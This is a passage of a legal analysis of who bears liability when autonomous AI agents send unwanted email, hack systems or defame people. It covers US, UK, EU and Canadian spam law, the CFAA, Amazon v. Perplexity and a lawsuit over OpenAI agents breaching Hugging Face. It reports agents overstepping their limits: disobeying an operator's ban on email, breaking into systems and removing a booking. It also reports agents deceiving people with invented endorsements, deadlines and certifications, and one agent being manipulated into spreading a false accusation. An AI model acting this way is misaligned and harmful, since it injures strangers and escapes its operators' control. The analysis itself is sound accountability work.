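Congress's reasons for the Act apply equally to the thank-you notes. In the statute's findings, Congress cited the time people spend reading and discarding unwanted messages, and the risk that they will overlook mail they want. But a law against non-commercial email would be hard to defend in the United States. In 2008, Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a state spam law because it also prohibited anonymous bulk email with political or religious content, which the Constitution protects.

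### Who sent an email that nobody chose?

The Act applies to a person who "initiates" a message, which means originating it, transmitting it or procuring someone else to do so. For the accounting app, the company's best defence might be that no human decided to send the emails, but the definition does not require the person to choose the recipient or read the text.

The company can reply that a message originates with whoever decides to send it, and that the agent decided to send this one. When a company sends a newsletter with a mail-merge program, an employee at least supplies the list of addresses. This argument is weak for a sales campaign, because accepting it would let a company escape the Act by automating the choice of recipients. It is stronger if the operator had forbidden the emails, as in the variation where a Village agent ignores Binksmith's ban. No court appears to have decided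 either kind of case.

The part about procuring probably does not apply to the operator's own agent. It covers someone who intentionally pays or induces "another person" to send the message, and software is not a person. The procuring part would matter if the software company had hired a marketing firm that used an agent. Both companies could then be initiators of the emails, because the Act allows a message to have more than one. The software company would also be the "sender", which the Act defines as an initiator whose own product or website the email promotes.

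Mail providers have an exemption for "routine conveyance", the automatic handling of messages for which "another person has identified the recipients". The exemption would probably cover Google, although read literally it would not, because no person identified the forty designers. Its purpose is to protect companies that merely carry the mail, so a court would probably treat the operator as having identified the designers through the agent. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the model provider, because its model may have picked the recipients and written the text. But if the agent is the operator's tool, the model is most naturally treated as part of that tool.

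A lack of human intent therefore matters less under CAN-SPAM than one might expect, because the rules on postal addresses and opt-outs apply regardless of what anyone knew. The subject-line rule, however, applies only if the person knew that the subject was likely to mislead, or if the circumstances made this clear. An operator who never looked at the subject lines might have a defence at first, but it would be hard to maintain after a few complaints.

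### Harvested addresses and new accounts

The Act treats address harvesting as an aggravated violation, but only for commercial email that already breaks one of the basic rules. The provision covers addresses that software collects from a website with a notice promising not to pass them on for mailings, and addresses that software generates by trying many combinations of names, letters and numbers. The sender must have known how the addresses were obtained, or the circumstances must have made it clear.

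Opus collected Pike's address automatically from GitHub, but the email was not commercial, so the harvesting rule did not apply. The autumn campaigns would have been a poor fit for the rule even if they had been commercial, because the agents mostly guessed plausible addresses for particular organisations, while the rule is about software that tries numerous variations.

A similar rule prohibits using automated means to register multiple email accounts for sending unlawful commercial email. It does not cover an agent that opens only one webmail account after losing its mailbox. But a technically accurate header still counts as misleading if the sender obtained the address under false pretences. If the accounting app's agent signed up for a single account with an invented name, its sales emails could break the header rule.

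The most serious spamming is a crime. One offence covers people who use false identities to register at least five accounts and then intentionally send bulk commercial email from them. Bulk means more than 100 messages in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. An agent that sent about 96 emails a day, as Opus did, would stay under the daily limit but pass the monthly one on the eleventh day. A prosecutor would also have to prove that a person intended to send the messages, which is difficult if the operator only asked the agent to find customers.

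### What a violation costs, and who can sue

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* sets this figure for several parts of the law that the FTC enforces, and The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) confirms that it applies to each violation. The amount usually rises with inflation every January, but the OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that it stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from collecting the price data.

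Each unlawful email can be a separate violation, so the forty sales emails could in theory cost the company about $2.1 million, though a court would consider how blameworthy the company was and what it could pay. To get a civil penalty, the FTC must also show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances made this clear. It can often get an order to stop without proving what anyone knew. An operator who had no idea what the agent was sending may therefore avoid the penalty but still be ordered to stop.

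PolicyRisk, a website on regulation, lists the FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and internet service providers as the Act's enforcers. The list does not include recipients, so the freelance designers could complain to the FTC but could not sue under the Act. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, required a provider to show harm beyond the ordinary annoyance of spam, so running a mail server is not enough to sue as a provider. A non-profit such as Sage faces even less risk of enforcement because the FTC has little authority over genuine non-profits, though state attorneys general could still act if its agents sent unlawful commercial email.

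CAN-SPAM overrides most state spam laws but allows those against falsehood and deception in commercial email. California lets recipients sue over certain deceptive commercial messages. In 2025, Washington's Supreme Court read its state's law as covering any false or misleading information in a subject line, in a case about sales that Old Navy had advertised as about to end. An agent that invents a "TODAY ONLY" deadline, as the Village's agents did, could make its operator liable in Washington if the email is selling something and the deadline is in the subject line.

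### Consent in Britain, the European Union and Canada

Under Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, nobody may send an individual unsolicited marketing by email, or instigate the sending of it, unless the recipient has already agreed or is an existing customer who was offered a way to refuse. "Individuals" includes sole traders but not limited companies. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts promoting a charity's aims as marketing, so the vaccination appeal would qualify, but it would not need consent if it went to an NGO that is a company. In 2025 Parliament added an exception for charities, but only for emails to people who have already supported them or shown an interest.

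Whether the operator instigated an email is a useful test when the operator did not choose that particular email. An English court held in 2006 that instigating requires positive encouragement, not just making the email possible. Telling an agent to find customers and giving it a mailbox looks like encouragement. If the operator had only asked the agent to tidy a calendar and it sent sales emails instead, the operator would have a stronger argument that it did not instigate them.

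The European Union's ePrivacy Directive has a similar rule for individuals and lets each member state decide how to protect organisations. Canada's anti-spam law also requires consent, but consent can be implied if people have conspicuously published their address without refusing unsolicited messages, and the email is relevant to their work. The freelance designers may have done this by putting their addresses on their websites, but an address that appears only after someone adds ".patch" to a GitHub link would hardly count as conspicuously published.

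The Canadian law applies to anyone who sends a commercial message or causes or permits one to be sent. "Permits" seems to cover an operator who learns what the agent is doing and leaves it running. The maximum penalty is C$1 million for an individual and C$10 million for an organisation, but a defendant who took proper care to prevent the violation is not liable. Recipients cannot sue under the law, because the government suspended the provision that would have let them do so in 2017, before it took effect.

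The table assumes that the designers trade under their own names and have no previous contact with the company.

| Law | Thank-you note to Pike | Appeal to an NGO | Sales campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CAN-SPAM | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed without consent if it follows the rules |
| Britain, marketing rules | Probably not covered | Covered, but no consent needed if the NGO is a company | Consent needed |
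| European Union, ePrivacy Directive | Probably not covered | Depends on the member state | Consent generally needed |
| Canada, anti-spam law | Not covered | Probably not covered if it only asks for a donation | Consent needed, though it may be implied |

European data protection law can apply to the thank-you note even though the marketing rules probably do not. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a named person's email address is personal data, even if it is public. An organisation that uses the address needs a legal ground, most likely a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the recipient's interests and reasonable expectations. A programmer who publishes code may expect questions about it, but it is less clear that they should expect an AI system to collect their address to send a thank-you note as part of an experiment.

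The GDPR also requires the organisation to tell recipients where it got their address, no later than its first message to them. An agent could easily include this in that message. In December 2024, the French regulator fined the company KASPR €240,000 for collecting contact details from LinkedIn, including some that users had chosen to hide. That case involved a commercial database, but taking an address from GitHub's code records raises a similar issue if the person's profile hides it.

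The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, normally the operator, has these duties. It still has them when the agent picks the addresses. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that regulators can fine an organisation only for intentional or negligent violations, but that its managers need not have known about them. Regulators could therefore fine a careless operator for an email that no human chose to send.

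These rules might not apply to Sage. The GDPR covers an organisation outside the EU only in certain situations, such as when it offers goods or services to people there. A single thank-you note from America probably does not qualify. A private person running an agent at home may also be exempt if the activity is purely personal, though it would be hard to describe writing to hundreds of strangers that way.

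Regulators have begun to address agents, but not specifically the email that agents decide to send. The Information Commissioner's Office's early report on agents, published in January 2026, treats organisations as responsible for ensuring that the agents they use comply with data protection law. Nair (2026), writing for the trade site Forkast, counts 20 AI cases brought by the FTC, which recovered $51 million, and says they focused on deceptive marketing, not on what AI systems did by themselves. There appears to be no public case in which a regulator has penalised an operator for such email.

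The lack of cases is weak evidence that such email is legal, because regulators depend heavily on complaints and an agent's emails may cause very few. In the United States, however, the thank-you notes led to no FTC case because CAN-SPAM gave the agency nothing to enforce.

### Hacking without a hacker's intent

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its best-known rule, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises it, makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

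Sending an ordinary email is not hacking, because mail servers exist to accept messages from strangers. In 1998, a federal court in Virginia applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to a spammer who had used AOL accounts to collect other members' addresses in breach of AOL's terms. The Supreme Court has since read the Act more narrowly, so breaking a website's terms is now a weaker basis for such a claim. The CFAA matters mainly when an agent gets into a system whose owner meant to keep it closed.

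When a person hacks into a computer, the intent that matters legally is their own. If an AI agent breaks in instead, the law has no way to treat the software as a defendant. The operator can be a defendant, but may have intended only that the agent finish its task. The OpenAI agent that obtained non-public files from Australia's Medicare statistics portal, for example, had been asked to research medical spending. OpenAI may well have expected it to visit government websites, but that is different from intending it to get past their restrictions.

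A prosecutor could argue that the operator intended the agent to do whatever the task required. That argument is convincing if the operator told the agent to ignore access controls, or had seen it get past them before and changed nothing. It is much weaker if the operator gave an innocent task and could not have expected a break-in. The Indian Express reports that several law firms have told clients that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing that the intent requirement could limit hacking laws because legislators wrote it for humans, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

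Intent is easier to prove once the operator has been warned. Suppose an agent enters a company's server and the company tells the operator. If the operator leaves the agent running with the same goal and it enters the server again, the operator can no longer claim not to have known it might do so.

Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, but only for losses of at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes. A small organisation whose volunteer spends an afternoon changing passwords may not have lost that much. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent.

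### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can find and buy things for its user. Amazon did not want the assistant in its store and sued in November 2025. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August 2026 (The Indian Express gives the date as 5 August).

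The dispute was about who had accessed Amazon's computers, and the court held that it was the user rather than Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon could argue that Perplexity was directing the visit, because the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the court's description of this process.

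McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which the court read as a person or an organisation. The court wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's argument could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. It reached the same result under California's hacking law.

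Amazon had relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook users' data with their permission. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court in Amazon's case distinguished the earlier one because Power Ventures had itself accessed Facebook's computers.

The ruling is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" may suggest. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and sent the case back for further proceedings. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Amazon can still use its terms of service to restrict what its users do. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a company that does more to help its users' agents might, at some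 undefined point, itself become the party that gains access.

The ruling is not reassuring for someone who runs an OpenClaw agent, because responsibility moves towards the operator if the agent is a tool and the user is the person who gains access. But an Amazon customer who asks for a particular pair of shoes has directed the visit much more closely than an operator who sets a goal and leaves the agent unsupervised. The court did not have to decide whether that operator also "accesses" every system the agent enters, or does so intentionally.

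The ruling also does little to help OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In Perplexity's case a customer had started each visit, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test. If the user of a tool is the one who gains access, then OpenAI itself gained access to Hugging Face.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

A California case may be the first to test this reasoning. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. LASST's position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone or something else to do so.

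Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites a state law in force since January. The law bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps LASST, but it must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The Indian Express notes that the law also preserves other defences, such as that the company's conduct did not lead to the injury.

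LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023 under the state's unfair competition law, which LASST also uses. The argument therefore has some chance, but a court could rule on LASST's right to sue without ever deciding what OpenAI knew. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

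### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap in the CFAA. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act has separate rules for two groups:

| | Operators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | They knowingly run the agent | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
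| What makes them liable | The agent recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | They failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Developers could face civil and criminal liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit CFAA offences. MeriTalk's account does not mention a new right for victims to sue. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that at the Senate hearing on 30 September, Ohm proposed giving consumers a right to sue developers and deployers.

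The rule for operators is ambiguous. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway, and it is unclear how an agent could be reckless in this sense. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described the standard differently, as covering users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply, because a court can examine what the operator knew and what precautions they took. It would also be fairer to an operator who ran a well-tested agent with sensible limits and was unlucky.

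The developers' rule would reach further than the CFAA does now. A company that had seen its model break into systems during testing could hardly deny that it had reason to know what the model could do. The dispute would then be over which safeguards were reasonable. That question could be difficult for a volunteer project such as OpenClaw, whose program can run commands on a computer but depends on somebody else's model for any hacking ability.

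The bill is not law. LaCasse wrote on 2 October that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had already introduced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described what would happen "if it passes". President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing put more emphasis on competition with China. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a separate bill with a similar name.

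The AI Agent Accountability Act would not cover ordinary spam even if Congress passed it, because its rules depend on hacking. If an agent broke into a charity's donor database and emailed everyone in it, the break-in could make the operator liable, but the bill would not apply if the agent had found the same people's addresses on public websites.

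## Civil liability and terms of service

An operator may already have accepted responsibility for an agent by agreeing to the terms of a forum or an AI company. Those terms matter when the operator and the companies dispute who should bear a loss, but they don't settle whether someone who received the agent's emails and never agreed to the terms can claim damages.

### What operators agree to

Moltbook opened in January 2026 with five short rules. Under these, according to AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, agents were responsible for what they posted, and their owners had to monitor and manage them. Days after Meta bought the site in March, longer terms replaced the rules and made users "solely responsible" for their agents. DigitalToday reports the same change, citing Business Insider. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the clause as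 applying to agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

AI companies use similar clauses. According to Dickinson Wright, the updated commercial terms of one of the largest companies make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

| Terms | Who is responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, January 2026 | The agent, while its owner monitors it | What the agent posts |
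| Moltbook, March 2026 | The user alone | Any action or omission of the agent |
| A large AI company's commercial terms | The business customer alone | Mistakes by the company's AI |

Moltbook's January rule had little legal effect, because nobody can sue an agent or collect money from it. The March clause is also broader because it isn't limited to posts on Moltbook. Read literally, it covers an email that an agent sends from its operator's mailbox. But the operator makes this promise to Moltbook, not to the person who receives the email.

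Suppose the company that sells the accounting app has its agent email 2,000 freelance designers. The agent invents a claim that the tax authority has certified the app. One designer believes it, files her taxes with the app and has to pay a $3,000 penalty. She sues the software company and the model provider, and a court holds each liable for the full amount, so she can collect it from either. The court assigns 80% of the fault to the software company and 20% to the provider.

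Without a contract, the software company would end up paying $2,400 and the provider $600. If their contract makes the software company reimburse the provider, the software company bears the whole $3,000. The designer is entitled to $3,000 in both cases. If the software company has gone bankrupt, the provider has to pay her in full, and its right to reimbursement is worth little.

The designer usually can't enforce the contract either, because the two companies didn't make it for her benefit. It might still help her as evidence, since an operator that accepted sole responsibility for an agent's actions would struggle to claim that nobody had suggested monitoring the agent.

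It may also be unclear whether the operator agreed to the terms. Agents register themselves by following Moltbook's instructions, although the operator then confirms ownership. Dickinson Wright notes that under laws in nearly every American state, software can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. But a law firm's article republished on Mondaq treats it as an open question whether consumers have received notice of terms that their agent accepted for them. Moltbook also accepts users from the age of 13. In most American states, people under 18 can cancel most of their contracts, though they can still be sued for negligence.

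Several proposals would limit these clauses. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. The text published by the U.S. Congress includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations." According to an analysis on Mondaq, the bill would make user terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably restrict liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would void business contracts that move a leading developer's liability onto others. In the example, the provider would then have to bear its own $600.

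### Software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires both to consent. A computer program cannot consent, and the Restatement treats it as an instrument of the person using it.

Dickinson Wright argues that treating an AI agent as a tool hurts companies. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee had abandoned the job for their own purposes, but a company can't use that defense for a tool. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, in The Straits Times, quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who sees an advantage for companies. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, he writes, the company would be liable, but the law treats an AI agent "very differently,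 at least for now".

An employer has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. A tool cannot commit a legal wrong, so the victim must show that the operator did something wrong. Treating the agent as a tool therefore removes one of the operator's excuses, but it also prevents the victim from relying on the employer rule, which would be the easiest way to win.

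Courts may still borrow ideas from agency law to decide what an operator authorised. The Mondaq article on agency explains three of them, which the following examples apply to the accounting app:

- **Actual authority.** The company tells the agent to offer discounts, or has watched it do so for months without objecting.
- **Apparent authority.** The company gives the agent an address on its own domain and introduces it as a sales assistant, so a designer reasonably believes its offer of a free year.
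- **Ratification.** The company discovers that the agent invented the tax certification and knowingly keeps the fees from customers who believed it.

Apparent authority depends on what the operator did, not on what the agent claimed. The designer would therefore have a much weaker case if the agent had opened a free webmail account and described itself there as the company's representative.

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision is useful against an operator who blames the agent, but it involved a customer who had gone to the airline's own website for information,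 and someone who gets an email from a stranger's agent has no such relationship with the operator.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let job applicants argue that Workday, which supplies screening software, was an agent of the employers who used the software. The case may help people sue an AI vendor. But Workday is a company and can be a legal agent, so the case doesn't give software that status.

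None of this would entitle Rob Pike to compensation. The thank-you email he received contained no promise that Sage would have to keep, and nobody disputes that Sage had let its agents send email.

### Suing an operator for carelessness

Negligence is the most likely basis for a lawsuit over harm that nobody intended. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel for congressional staff in October that the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

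The 2,000 designers would have trouble showing that they were owed a duty of care. American courts readily find a duty to take care not to injure strangers physically, but they are much more reluctant to find one when the loss is only financial. An exception may help the designer who paid the $3,000 penalty. A business that supplies information to influence someone's purchase can owe that person a duty to take care that the information is true. The Air Canada customer won on a similar basis. The other 1,999 designers lost only a little time, and a court would probably find no duty to protect them from that loss.

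To decide whether the company took reasonable precautions, a court may use a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution even though

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an employee needs one minute to check each email and earns $30 an hour, so B is 50 cents. If one email in 2,000 leads to a loss of $3,000, then P × L is $1.50, three times the cost of checking. The company should therefore have checked the emails. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but under this test it is hard to justify skipping a cheap precaution against a serious loss.

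Reasonable care also includes choosing a suitable vendor, testing the agent, monitoring it and responding to incidents, according to the Mondaq article. This standard will probably become stricter as businesses learn how agents fail.

An operator is negligent only if it could have foreseen the risk. In *The Straits Times*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it over the Hugging Face incident, but that later defendants could not. He says that proving someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

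Test results will make it even harder for defendants to claim that they were surprised. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). A rate from a safety evaluation is a poor guide to how often an agent will misbehave while doing office work, but a large company could hardly deny knowing that agents can misbehave. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has a better excuse for not having read the research.

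The designers don't need evidence from safety tests, because the harm in their case is more ordinary. Tekofsky had described agents inventing endorsements in 2025. According to Dickinson Wright's summary, OpenAI's own list of its agents' misconduct includes spamming other organisations' websites. An operator only has to foresee harm of that general kind, not the exact lie or victim.

Causation is easier to prove in this example. The designer would show that she would not have used the app without the false claim, and that the app caused the penalty. The company might reply that she should have checked with the tax authority, and a court could reduce her damages if it agreed. If hidden text on a web page had hijacked the agent, the company could also blame whoever planted it. This defence is weaker if the company knew about prompt injection and still let the agent email strangers.

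She might not need the agent's logs to show that something had gone wrong. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares such cases to a self-driving car running a red light, which a court can treat as evidence of fault without studying the car's data. An email with an invented certification is similar evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model, the agent software or the instructions were at fault. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for the companies that host or deploy the model.

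### When the loss is too small to sue over

The other 1,999 designers' claims would probably fail because their injury is so slight. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over almost two years. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim that he had interfered with its property, because the emails neither damaged nor slowed its computers. The time employees spent reading and discussing the emails did not count as an injury to the computers.

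Even if a court accepted lost time as an injury, few people would sue. A designer who spends two minutes on an email and values her time at $30 an hour has lost $1. California charges $30 to file a small claim, so she would need compensation for an hour of lost time just to cover the fee.

A joint lawsuit would hardly be better, so the operator pays nothing for the time its agent wasted. The 2,000 designers together lost about 67 hours, worth about $2,000. A lawyer who took a third of the damages would earn $667, less than two hours' pay at $400 an hour. The lawyer would also have to find the other recipients, whose names are in the operator's Sent folder.

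Agents can cause small losses in other ways too. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, who would have little reason to hire a lawyer over one class.

The law can make small losses worth suing over by setting a fixed amount of damages. An American who receives an unlawful fax advertisement can claim $500 without proving any loss, and up to three times as much if the sender acted wilfully. If a law did the same for unwanted email from agents, the 2,000 designers could claim $1 million in total. But Sage would have owed $50,500 for the 101 emails in AI Digest's account of Christmas, which is harsh for messages that took each recipient a minute or two to read. A smaller fixed sum, or a warning before the payments began, would be fairer to careless operators but would attract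 fewer lawsuits.

Public officials can act when no individual has enough reason to. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. These officials are likely to concentrate on large companies rather than on small cases, such as forty emails sent from somebody's home computer.

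### When an agent damages someone's reputation

A person whom an agent falsely accuses may have a much larger loss and a better claim. *When AI Speaks For Itself* (Reingold, 2026) explains Canadian defamation law with an example that closely resembles the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The victim must show that the words referred to them, reached at least one other person, and would lower their reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. They don't have to prove that the defendant was careless or meant any harm.

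Reingold argues that an operator might count as a publisher for assisting the agent, either by giving it certain goals or by failing to add safeguards. The company that developed the agent could also be liable if it controlled the safeguards and objectives that shaped the post. No Canadian court had yet applied *Moffatt* to defamation in this way. It would be simpler to treat the agent as a tool that the operator used to publish the words.

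In *Agents of Chaos*, an impostor told the agent Ash that a named man was threatening violence, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. If the man were real and the accusation false, the email would meet all three Canadian conditions. The impostor would be the most obvious defendant, but the operator could also be at risk despite never having seen the message.

In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence too. Ash's operator had left the agent free to email every contact without approval, which might be negligent. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is very difficult to prove when the operator has not read the statement, which is one reason an operator who pays no attention may be legally safer than one who reads everything.

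Defamation law would not have covered most of the Village's emails. The thank-you notes were flattering. The false claims about Heifer misused the charity's name, but saying that a charity recommends a benefits tool doesn't ordinarily harm its reputation. Heifer would have had a stronger argument if the tool had turned out to be a scam.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over content that somebody else provided, so the forum where an agent publishes a false accusation is usually protected. Moltbook could probably rely on it for its members' posts. A model provider's protection is less certain, because its own model wrote the words.

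### Is an agent a defective product?

Product liability lets a victim sue the company that made an agent instead of the person who ran it. The two main arguments in the Mondaq article are that the design was defective, for example because the agent didn't ask for human approval before taking risky actions, and that the developer failed to warn users about known dangers. People suing over chatbots already use the design argument to avoid Section 230, since their complaint is about the product rather than what someone published with it.

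The victim must usually show that a safer design was feasible. This should be easy for unwanted email, because Sage later built a tool that made its agents ask before contacting strangers. A warning to users would have done less, because it wouldn't have reached the people who received the agents' emails.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that AI systems can change after release, which complicates the idea of a fixed design, and that liability is difficult to divide among developers, deployers and users.

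A newer case more closely resembles that of someone who receives an email from an unknown agent. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She has sued only the company that made the tool, and her complaint doesn't identify the users who requested the images, according to *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026). If this approach succeeds, other victims could seek damages without tracing an operator, though they would still need to know which company made the model or the agent.

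Product liability mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to claims for wasted time or purely financial loss. It also mostly applies to businesses that sell products, so a volunteer who gives software away may not be liable under it. A developer can also be hard to identify when several people have modified an open-weight model.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

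The non-profit LASST cites California's AB 316 in its lawsuit against OpenAI because the law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims over AI and robots, points out that the law applies to individuals as well as companies. The law does not make them strictly liable, which would mean having to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

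A defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another person or company. Suppose Sage had banned emails to strangers, an agent had disobeyed, and a recipient had sued in California. Sage could not argue that it wasn't responsible because the agent made the decision. But it could use the ban to show that it had taken reasonable care.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent did it by itself, but still lets them argue that nobody could have predicted it would. The two arguments may be hard to separate, because the evidence for both may be the same transcript. The law will therefore make the most difference where the harm was predictable and the defendant's only real argument was that a machine had chosen it, as with an operator who gives an agent an email account and a list of strangers to contact.

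### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer than American law on whether software is a product. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems that a company provides over the internet. EU countries must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective and caused their damage. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

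A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim under it. For each harm in the table, the assumed cause is a defect in a commercially supplied agent.

| Harm | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes a stranger's family photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Its messages cause a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, as personal injury |
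| It deletes a design company's client files | No, because the data are professional and the victim is a company |
| A designer loses money by believing a false claim | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It publishes someone's private address | No, because the directive excludes violations of privacy |
| It sends an unwanted thank-you email | No, because there is no damage of a kind that the directive covers |

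The directive therefore offers almost nothing to people who receive ordinary unwanted email. It is also aimed at manufacturers and other businesses that supply a product, not at operators who only use one. A claim against the operator depends on the law of each member state. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

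The directive does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies without any commercial activity. This exemption may protect the OpenClaw project, but the project's position has been more complicated since OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, in February (Fortune, 2026). A business that sells a product with OpenClaw built in could be liable for defects in that product.

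### Paying without being at fault

American officials have recently shown more interest in lawsuits than in new safety rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by autonomous agents or how careful a developer must be. Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

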